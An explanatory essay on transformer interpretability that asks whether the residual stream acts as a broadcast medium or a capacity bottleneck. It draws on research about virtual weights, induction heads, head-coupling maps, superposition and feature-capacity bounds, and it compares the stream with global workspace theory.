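# Is the Transformer's Residual Stream a Broadcast Medium or a Bottleneck?

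## What is the residual stream, and what would make it a broadcast medium or a bottleneck?

The residual stream is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a transformer keeps for each token of its input. The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its results to it, and the model predicts the next token from the vector's final value. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. The paper also calls it one of the model's "bottleneck activations", because far more neurons write to it and read from it than it has dimensions.

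Later writers have mostly taken up the first description. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, compare the stream to a memory bus, the shared line over which the parts of a computer exchange data. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares it to a wide radio band with room for millions of channels that barely interfere with one another. The same vector can be both a broadcast medium and a bottleneck, and how far each description holds depends on the model's mechanisms.

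### From prompt to prediction

When a transformer receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and combines this with information about the token's position. If we treat each word as one token, this produces five residual streams, one per position. At this stage, the stream at the last position holds little beyond the word "in" and its place in the sentence. A transformer with no layers would have to predict the next token from that alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best such a model could do is reproduce which words tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

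Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). The attention block contains many heads, which work in parallel and are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. From the stream at each position, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. At "in", the head compares the query from that position with the keys from that position and all earlier ones. It converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, using softmax(q · k / √dₖ), where dₖ is the number of entries in the key. It then takes the weighted average of the values, expands the result to the full width of the stream and adds it to the stream at "in". The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values determine what information it moves. In the example, a head might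 put most of its weight on "Tower", where earlier layers have already assembled the meaning of the whole name, and copy that meaning into the stream at "in".

The MLP block works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream. Neurons that respond to the Eiffel Tower could add a vector that stands for Paris. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at "in" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model picks "Paris", it appends the word to the text and runs again to predict the next token. Real models spread a lookup like this over many heads and neurons, but the order of operations is the same.

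### The stream as a sum

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the process as a running total. At any one position, the stream after layer ℓ is

hₗ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₗ

Here h₀ is the starting state, and each Δ is the sum of what all of one layer's heads and its MLP block add to the stream. In the usual design, the heads read the stream as the previous layer left it, and the MLP block reads it after the heads have added their outputs.

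Suppose a stream has only three numbers and starts at (1, 0, 0). A head adds (0, 2, 0) and an MLP block adds (0, 0, 1), so the total is (1, 2, 1). A neuron many layers later can recover the head's 2 by weighing only the second number. Reading the 2 does not remove it, so a hundred other neurons can read it as well. It stays in place until a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. All of this favours the broadcast view. But a fourth independent message would have to share directions with the first three, so any component that read it would also pick up some of them. Large models appear to tolerate a good deal of such overlap, known as superposition.

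The vector's width, d, is the number of values it contains. Elhage and colleagues put it at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Designers fix d in advance, and it does not grow for a long prompt or a hard question. Raising it takes much more compute because, as *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out, widening the stream of a plain transformer also widens every attention and MLP computation. A single attention head uses far fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128. In a model of width 8,192 with 128-dimensional heads, each value vector has one sixty-fourth as many numbers as the stream it comes from.

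The equation leaves out normalisation. Before each read, most current models rescale the vector to a standard size. This discards the vector's length, as Liang and colleagues note, and one common variant also discards the average of its entries. A component therefore responds to a message's size relative to the whole vector, not its absolute size. Suppose a head writes a message of length 5 into a stream of length 10. If later layers lengthen the stream to 50 and leave the message alone, the message goes from half the stream's length to a tenth. Elhage and colleagues fold normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which is exact except for a scaling factor that varies from vector to vector. That factor matters for capacity because each addition can make everything already in the stream relatively fainter.

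When a model generates text, it uses a key-value cache to store the keys and values that each head computed at earlier positions, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Heads at the new position read from this cache. The cache grows with the text while the width of each stream stays the same, so the model's total memory grows even though no single vector does. A new position never receives an earlier stream in full, only the keys and values that heads extracted from it. Because those keys and values are computed from the stream, Liang and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. They exclude some less common designs, such as models whose layers share keys and values and models that keep several streams side by side.

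### Broadcast, bottleneck, workspace

A channel is a *broadcast medium* if many later components can and do use content that one component has written once. The definition requires actual use because the sum above guarantees only that every later component at the same position has access to the content, not that more than one of them uses it.

A *bottleneck* is a passage that information has to go through and whose limited capacity determines what gets through. Elhage and colleagues had this in mind when they compared the number of neurons with the number of dimensions in the stream. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. This ratio makes a bottleneck plausible but doesn't prove there is one, because the neurons may pass on much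 less information than their number suggests.

A railway station's loudspeakers are both a broadcast medium and a bottleneck. Passengers on every platform hear each announcement, but the system can carry only one announcement at a time. On a morning with forty delays and time for ten announcements, thirty delays go unannounced. A system can also have one property without the other. A private telephone line between two offices has limited capacity but only one listener, so it can be a bottleneck without being a broadcast medium. The philosophical essay *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) raises the possibility of the reverse, AI systems with so much capacity that large amounts of information reach many subsystems without needing a special clearing-house.

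A *limited-capacity workspace* is a shared store that holds few items at a time, selects what enters, and makes it available to many processes. A station's loudspeakers come close to this when somebody in the office decides which ten delays to announce.

### Global workspace theory

The idea of such a workspace comes from research on human consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the late 1980s, drawing on blackboard systems, AI programs in which many specialised modules shared and updated one data structure. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture on the theory's history, describes specialised processors, for recognising faces for example, that operate in parallel and outside consciousness. At any moment a single coalition of them sends its output to a workspace with limited capacity, which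 broadcasts it to all the other processors. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, give a neural version of the theory, in which neurons with long-range connections amplify one content, spread it across the brain and inhibit competing contents. Entry to the workspace is sudden and all-or-none, and they call it ignition. In their simulations the same brief stimulus sometimes faded out on its way up through the sensory areas, and sometimes crossed a threshold and set off self-sustaining activity across the whole network. While one content occupies the workspace, a second cannot ignite. They use this to explain the attentional blink, in which people who have just noticed one stimulus miss another that follows within a few hundred milliseconds.

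Global workspace theory is contested as an account of the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against a rival theory on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of both theories had helped fix in advance. Some of the workspace predictions held, but the researchers found a general lack of ignition when a stimulus disappeared, which counts against a central part of the neural version. This matters less for transformers, because the theory describes in detail a system that is both a broadcast medium and a bottleneck, and part of a neural network could fit that description even if the brain does not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims to have found something of the kind inside the residual stream. The fit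 would have to be in function, since the paper concedes that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and no recurrent loops within a forward pass.

### Four tests

*Reach* is the number of later components that read a given message. The model's weights show which components could read it, and experiments that remove or alter the message show which ones depend on it. High reach is necessary for broadcast but is weak evidence for a workspace. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, lists structures that could be mistaken for one: a densely connected hub that sends the same signal everywhere and so conveys little information, or a broadcaster that affects many regions but takes in almost nothing. To show the difference, Kanai built an artificial network of 64 nodes with four specialist modules, a small group that mediated between them,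 and three decoys: a hub, a group that only received, and a group that only sent. Identifying the true mediator required separate measures of capacity, the match between input and output, the number of independent routes, and breadth.

*Capacity* is how much the channel can hold while its contents remain distinguishable to the components that read from it. Width gives a first estimate, but it isn't enough on its own because superposition can let a model represent more features than the channel has dimensions.

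*Competition* means that one content displaces another. A channel with limited capacity may have no competition if it runs well below its limit. Competition also comes in degrees. A new message may only add some noise to the reading of an old one, or it may push the old one out completely, as ignition is supposed to do in the brain. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by strengthening one content and checking whether the other becomes a little harder to read or stops having any effect.

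*Selection* means that some mechanism determines what enters, preferably according to the task at hand. The residual stream itself has no gate, since whatever a component writes is added to it. Any selection has to happen in the components, through the weights that heads assign to positions and the conditions under which neurons become active. Workspace theorists usually treat selection as a consequence of limited capacity. In the account of the theory in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), the bottleneck creates the need for selective attention. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) also puts limited capacity and selection under one heading in its indicators for assessing AI systems, as listed in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). In a transformer it is safer to test them separately, because a crowded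 vector could become noisier without any selection among its contents.

Results can differ depending on which channel is tested. The whole vector at a position has thousands of dimensions, and every later component at that position can read it. One head's channel between positions has perhaps 128, and because its attention weights must sum to one, more weight on "Tower" leaves less for the other words. A small part of the stream, such as the J-space that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, could hold only a few concepts at a time and still be read by more components than the rest of the vector. The vector may therefore be uncrowded even if a head can carry only a few items, and it may store thousands of features of which only a handful are widely used.

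## Who reads what a layer writes?

A component reads the residual stream through fixed weights that pick out certain directions, so a message in any other direction has no effect on it. Elhage and colleagues showed how to calculate the match between a message and a component's weights, and later studies of communication inside transformers have built on their work.

### Virtual weights

In the earlier example of a stream with three numbers, suppose a neuron in layer 2 writes along (0, 1, 0). With an activation of 2, it adds (0, 2, 0) to the stream. A neuron in layer 30 reads with the weights (0, 0.6, 0.8), so this addition contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to its input. Each unit of activation in the first neuron adds 0.6 to the input of the second. This 0.6 is the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights,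 because the model doesn't store them anywhere. The virtual weights between two whole layers form a matrix, which is the later layer's input matrix times the earlier layer's output matrix.

The calculation works because layers only add to the stream, and because components read and write it by linear operations (apart from the scaling by normalisation). Layer 2 is connected to layer 30 as directly as to layer 3. Only the angle between a writer's direction and a reader's direction matters, so the individual numbers in the vector have no special meaning. Rotating the stream and all the matrices that touch it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

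A head can therefore write information that only some later components read. Each head uses so few dimensions that two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap, and a component that reads only one subspace gets nothing from the other. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for the layers in between. They still expected the stream's bandwidth to be "in very high demand". For example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has a 768-dimensional stream and 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, so the heads of a single layer could fill the entire stream.

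### Deleting a message

A message stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so deletion would be one way to free up space. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of deletion in the weights. Some neurons had input and output weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they subtracted whatever they detected. Some heads attended mainly to their own position and wrote back something like the negative of what they had read. Elhage and colleagues called this "memory management", but warned that a component with such weights might delete a message only in certain contexts.

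Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for the pattern in 12 newer models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. They computed the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights. A neuron with a cosine near 1 adds more of what it detects, one with a cosine near −1 removes what it detects, and one with a cosine near 0 writes something else. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons write along a direction they also read, and more than 80% of those belong to a type that usually strengthens what it detects. Fewer neurons remove what they detect, and these are mostly near the end, although some models, such as OLMo, also have a group of them in the middle.

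This only partly fits memory management. Clearing space should be most useful in the middle of a model, when many layers have yet to write, but most of these neurons do the opposite there. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late neurons remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token, but they haven't tested this by ablation. The removal is also imprecise. Cosines close to −1 are rare, and a neuron with a cosine of −0.6 puts only 36% of its output's squared length into cancelling the message. One neuron in OLMo-7B weakens the signal for the word "again" in some contexts and strengthens it in others. So most of what a layer writes probably stays in the stream, and later components have to pick out what they use.

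### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues worked out one case of this in detail, the induction head, in small models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" and the latest word is "Marta", the head raises the probability of "Kowalski". It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it can't depend on which words usually go together.

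The mechanism needs two heads. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and records in the stream at "Kowalski" that the preceding token was "Marta". The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from the subspace that holds this record. At the second "Marta", its query matches the key at "Kowalski", so it attends to that position and copies "Kowalski". The match would fail if the first head wrote along directions that the induction head doesn't read.

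A head reads the stream to compute its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's query. In K-composition, it changes how a position matches that query, and in V-composition, it changes what the later head copies. The induction head relies on K-composition. Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score to measure each kind, which compares the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves.

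In the two-layer model they studied most closely, the induction heads at first seemed to read from a single earlier head. After the team found and fixed a bug in its software, the corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Some channels between heads are extremely narrow. *Talking Heads* (2024) found cases of Q- and V-composition that used only one or two dimensions, but no such channel in its example of K-composition.

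### A map of every connection

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* extends the composition score from a few chosen heads to every pair of components in which the first can affect the second. It covers seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, one GPT-Neo model, and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For each pair the paper calculates a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

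The earlier component writes through the matrix W, and the later one reads through the matrix R. The bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product RW contains the virtual weights, and dividing by the sizes of R and W keeps a pair from scoring highly just because its weights are large. C is 0 if the later component reads nothing that the earlier one writes. It is 1 only if the earlier component writes in a single direction and the later one reads only from that direction.

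With one neuron writing to another, C is simply the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their directions. The neurons in the earlier example, with directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), score 0.6. In three dimensions, two random directions score at least that much 40% of the time, but in a wide stream this practically never happens. A vector of length 1 has squared components that add up to 1 along any set of d perpendicular axes. If the vector points in a random direction, each axis gets 1/d on average, so

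E[C²] = 1/d

The paper proves that this average holds for every kind of component, including whole heads. At d = 768, the average is about 0.0013. Its square root, 0.036, is the typical size of C for two unrelated neurons.

GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in which one is in an earlier layer than the other. By chance, about 14 of these pairs would score above 0.2 and none above 0.5, but 140,927 score above 0.2 and 2,066 score above 0.5. The links in these 2,066 pairs are probably in use, because the two neurons' activities tend to be correlated on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen pairs. Still, only about one pair in 4,400 scores above 0.2, and the great majority score about what they would by chance.

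Heads need a different measure because they use many directions. Suppose one head writes evenly to 64 dimensions and another reads evenly from the same 64. The match is perfect, but C is only 0.125, because each of the writer's directions lines up with just one of the reader's 64. The paper therefore measures how many standard deviations a pair's C² lies from the average for randomly oriented heads. In an untrained model, 2–3% of pairs lie more than two standard deviations above that average, and about as many lie more than two below. Averaged over queries, keys and values, 70–89% of pairs in the trained models lie outside these limits.

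These departures from chance go in both directions. For the keys in GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs are coupled more strongly than chance and 34% more weakly. For the values, the figures are 25% and 65%. In pairs coupled more weakly than chance, the later head's reading directions are closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's writing directions than random directions would be, so the later head reads little of what the earlier one writes. In two Pythia models with public training checkpoints, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the weaker-than-chance coupling developed later.

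Avoidance might be a way to keep messages separate in a crowded stream, but the paper does not establish its cause. Heads avoid one another especially often in the last layers of GPT-2 small. This may simply be because some of these heads write mainly for the final prediction, so their output would be of little use to other heads.

A connection can also be weak even if its score is two standard deviations from chance, because chance scores vary so little in a wide stream. The paper also applies a stricter test, comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart. By that test, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small (3.7%) stand out.

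A few sources have many readers. In GPT-2 small, the heads and neurons of every layer read the token embeddings more strongly than chance, and the share of neurons that do so grows with depth. Most heads in the first two layers (layers 0 and 1) also have many later readers. By contrast, the heads of layers 1 and 2 read the position embeddings, but almost all other heads avoid them. The heads of layer 0 couple strongly with the unembedding and with heads in the last two layers, but avoid the heads of layers 1 to 7.

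Any later component could therefore read any message in the residual stream, but training tunes most readers to particular writers. As far as the weights can show, the token embeddings are a broadcast, while many links between heads look more like private channels.

### Removing a community or a direction

A clustering algorithm sorted the connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so they don't correspond to stages of processing. The five heads that behave most clearly like induction heads are all in one community of 30, although the algorithm used only the model's weights.

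*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested this community on prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the same tokens. The first half is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second half easily. Performance is measured by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, in nats. In the intact model, loss falls from 12.6 nats in the first half to 0.2 in the second. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community with their averages removed 94.7% of this drop. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, typically removed about 2%.

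The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the gain in GPT-2 small but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, where removing the whole community destroyed 93.4%. Other heads in the community can evidently do much of what the induction heads do. This suggests that more heads can read the information needed for copying than the model needs at any one time, which is a modest form of broadcast.

The result is less clear in some of the other models. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads did almost as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it hardly isolates a specialised circuit. The paper tested only copying, so nobody has shown what the other communities do.

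The same paper then looked for directions that matter to the whole model. It added up the coupling of all heads, together with the embeddings and the unembedding, and found the ten directions that they use most. It chose the two with the highest ratio of information about position to information about token identity, because induction depends on the order of tokens. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace from the stream before every layer destroyed 82–96% of the copying gain in six models, including Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions. Deleting two random dimensions destroyed at most 3%.

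The paper calls the subspace "induction-critical", which is a fair description for GPT-2 small. In that model, the deletion barely changed the loss on the first, unpredictable half of the prompt but raised the loss on the second half from 0.25 to 11.9 nats. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so the damage wasn't confined to copying.

In the Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8 to 10 nats. A rise of 8 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 3,000. These models lost far more than the ability to copy, so copying may have failed partly because the models were failing in general. The two directions seem to carry something that much of the model depends on, as one would expect of a widely shared channel.

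### Possible and actual traffic

Weights show which messages could get through, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* acknowledges that it maps only these possible messages. A strong connection carries nothing if its writer is never active when its reader could use the message. Some connections may also exist by accident.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), explains how this happens. When a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, their directions have to overlap, so a component that reads one feature also acquires virtual weights from others. Olah and colleagues call these accidental weights interference weights. They trained two copies of such a network from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the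 other.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream, but about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and output scores. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output scores raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but other parts of the model reliably outweigh this connection.

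Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. A connection's size was a poor predictor of whether it mattered, since helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The same work reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model, many virtual weights join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. These results are a good reason not to count readers from weights alone, although they concern connections between features. The communication map covers whole heads and neurons, and the ablations show that at least some strong links between those matter.

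Researchers have to run the model on particular prompts to see which components actually use what a layer writes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) does this with attribution graphs, which follow the steps from a prompt to an answer through a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the original model to find why each head attends where it does. The method splits the stream into the contributions of earlier components, then splits each contribution along the directions that the head compares. It removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the head's attention to a given position falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that directed the head to that position.

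One task uses prompts such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the model should answer "Ana". In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, most signals occupied a single direction. Removing some of these signals often changed the model's performance on the task, although it left the stream almost unchanged. The average circuit in GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 signals, or fewer than two signals per node. This is few for a broadcast medium, but the count is an underestimate because the method includes only signals that affect where a head attends, and it stops once it has removed enough of them to change that.

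Heads also received different signals on different prompts. The circuits depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and more on the wording in Pythia. When Franco and colleagues gave a model the same task in four languages, the model reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them. A strong link between two heads can therefore carry several kinds of signal, and we can't tell from the weights which one it carries on a given prompt.

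All this evidence about reach comes from small models, and much of it from old ones. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the communication map covers models only up to 6.9 billion parameters. Some details differ in newer designs. In GPT-2, the neurons that remove what they detect are mostly in the earlier layers, whereas Gerstner and Schütze found them mostly in the later layers of the models they examined.

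## How much can one residual vector hold?

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". A stream of width d has only d directions at right angles to one another, so a model that kept its features perfectly separate could represent at most d of them, a few thousand in a typical language model. A language model probably needs far more. Superposition gets around the limit by storing features along directions that overlap slightly. The number of features that fit is then almost unlimited, but each one becomes harder to read as more of the others become active.

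### Directions that barely overlap

Suppose a model has m features. Feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and a strength xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The stream is the sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

A component that looks for feature i can take the dot product of the stream with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

The sum runs over all the other features. The first term is what the component needs, and the rest is interference, which stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular.

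Random directions in a wide stream are nearly perpendicular. The squared cosine between two of them averages 1/d, where d is the stream's width, so a typical cosine at a width of 4,096 is 1/64, or 0.016. Among 100,000 random directions at that width, on average fewer than one of the five billion pairs has a cosine beyond ±0.1. At twice the width, three billion random directions would also average fewer than one such pair. The number of directions that fit within a fixed cosine limit grows exponentially with d.

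*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound on the total overlap of any set of directions. When features far outnumber the d dimensions, even carefully placed directions can't have an average squared cosine noticeably below 1/d, which random directions already achieve. Training can still affect which features overlap, for instance by keeping the most important ones further apart.

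This is useful only because features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one token. Most sentences don't mention a dog, for example, and an inactive feature causes no interference. If all 100,000 features were active at strength 1, the typical interference in a reading would be about 5, too much to pick out a signal of 1. With 100 active, it would be about 0.16.

### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn this kind of storage by themselves. The input was a list of artificial features. Each was zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then tried to rebuild the list with

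x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalised squared errors, more heavily for features the researchers had labelled important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

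Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which shows why the ReLU matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂. h is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. A pair of ReLUs reads both correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on one input in 400, and the ReLUs recover about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear probe recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on information that a neuron could read.

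When Elhage and colleagues varied a feature's sparsity and importance in their toy models, the best solution switched abruptly between leaving the feature out, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. They cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Reading one feature among many

The interference in a wide stream is easy to estimate if the directions are random. Each other feature that is active at strength 1 adds a random cosine with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The variances of k such contributions add up to k/d, so the reading error has a standard deviation of

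√(k/d)

Suppose that a reader counts a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5, and that the model has a million features in a stream of width 4,096. The normal distribution then gives the following false alarms:

| Features active | Standard deviation of the error | False alarms among a million absent features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 300 | 0.27 | about 32,000 |
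| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 |

When 100 features are active, a neuron can read a single feature reliably, mistaking an absent feature for a present one about once in 1,500 cases. But a full list of the active features would include 700 false ones along with the 100 real ones. Raising the detection threshold to 0.75 leaves about one false positive but misses about five of the real features.

Interference affects weak features most. A feature at strength 0.1 can't be read reliably among 100 features at strength 1, because the typical error is larger than its signal. Normalisation doesn't help, since it scales the signal and the interference together.

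Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a width that is enough to keep all m readings accurate at once. For a typical set of k active features and no other noise, every reading is within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for 100 active features out of a million, with an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. At a width of 4,096, it allows only 26 active features. The formula is somewhat conservative, and the normal approximation used in the table allows about 30.

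*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) sets a harder requirement, that one fixed set of linear readers must work for every combination of k active features. In the worst case, all the overlaps push a reading the same way, so the error grows with k instead of √k. To keep the error below ε, each overlap has to stay below ε/k. Since the largest overlap can't be much smaller than 1/√d, this approach needs a width d of about (k/ε)², or 40,000 for 100 active features and an error of 0.5.

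Garg and colleagues prove that the required width still grows almost as fast as k² when a feature's reading direction can differ from its writing direction, at least when k is very small compared with the number of features. Separate directions allow two features to have similar writing directions, as long as each one's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the other's writing direction. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reader doesn't much change the required width. The ReLUs in the two-feature example work because they only have to be right on average, and the features are rarely active together.

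The vector contains the information, but the method of reading it limits what can be recovered. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the whole vector can recover k active features out of m with a width of only about k log(m/k), times a constant. For 100 features out of a million, k log(m/k) is about 920 with natural logarithms. This search takes many steps, while a neuron or a linear probe reads the vector in one. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this kind of decoding over several layers, but the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that trained models have them.

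### Counting bits

The amount of information in a set of active features is surprisingly small. To name which 100 of a million features are active, a code has to distinguish all the possible sets of 100, which takes

log₂ C(1,000,000, 100) ≈ 1,470 bits

A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits of raw storage, about 45 times the amount needed to name 100 active features. Recording the strength of each of those features to 8 bits would add only 800 bits. Naming 1,000 active features takes about 11,400 bits, roughly a sixth of the raw storage, but a simple reading already has an error of 0.49 at that point, so the vector becomes hard to read long before its storage is full.

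The 65,536 bits of raw storage are a generous upper limit, because a model can use all of them only if its components respond reliably to the last digit of every entry. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much information language models can extract from a vector in practice. They placed one trainable vector before the text, froze the model, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted each token of the text correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, with a width of 4,096, could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy.

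Much of ordinary text is predictable, so the vector only has to supply what the model can't guess. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. It removed an average of about 4,900 bits for passages from books and about 4,500 for random words, even though the model could reproduce only 792 tokens of random words. A text fitted if its total uncertainty was below a threshold specific to the model, whatever its length or subject.

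These 4,900 bits are about 7% of the raw storage and more than three times the number needed to identify 100 features out of a million. Width alone didn't determine the result. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have 2,048 dimensions, but the vector supplied about 800 bits to Pythia, the older model, and 2,100 to Llama. The difference must come from how well the rest of the model can read the vector.

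The experiment tested an input vector, not the residual stream midway through the model. Gradient descent found a separate vector for each text, and the model's own layers may never write similar vectors. The model could also use all its layers to decode the vector, and it produced the text one token at a time. The result shows that a single position can supply thousands of usable bits, but not that one component can read them all at once.

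### Evidence from scaling

If interference harms predictions, wider models should do better, and the improvement should follow the 1/d rule for squared overlaps. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this in a version of the 2022 toy model with an adjustable degree of superposition. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss depended on how many features the network had left out when there was little superposition.

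They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the tokens' output directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width cuts that part by almost half.

This agrees with the theory but is indirect evidence about the residual stream. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and measured overlaps only in the unembedding, so they didn't observe the features in the middle layers. Larger models are also deeper, and depth may account for part of the improvement. Widening the stream without changing the rest of the model would be a more direct test, and some newer architectures are designed to do this.

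### Computing with overlapping features

A model's layers have to compute new features from the stored ones, as well as store them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this problem. Given m features that are each either on or off, an MLP has to compute the AND of every pair, for instance "French" and "mentions a dog". The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or about 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features.

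Their construction shares neurons instead. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and activates only if at least two of them are on. To check whether two features are both on, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes set off these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are on. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows as √m, up to logarithmic factors, according to the paper's theorem, although the abstract gives the faster rate m^(2/3).

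The proof assumes on-off features, a fixed limit on how many are on, and a very large m. Shi and colleagues calculate that one of the logarithmic factors is about 25 billion for a million features in the version with separate inputs, so we can't use the theorem to work out how many neurons a real model would need.

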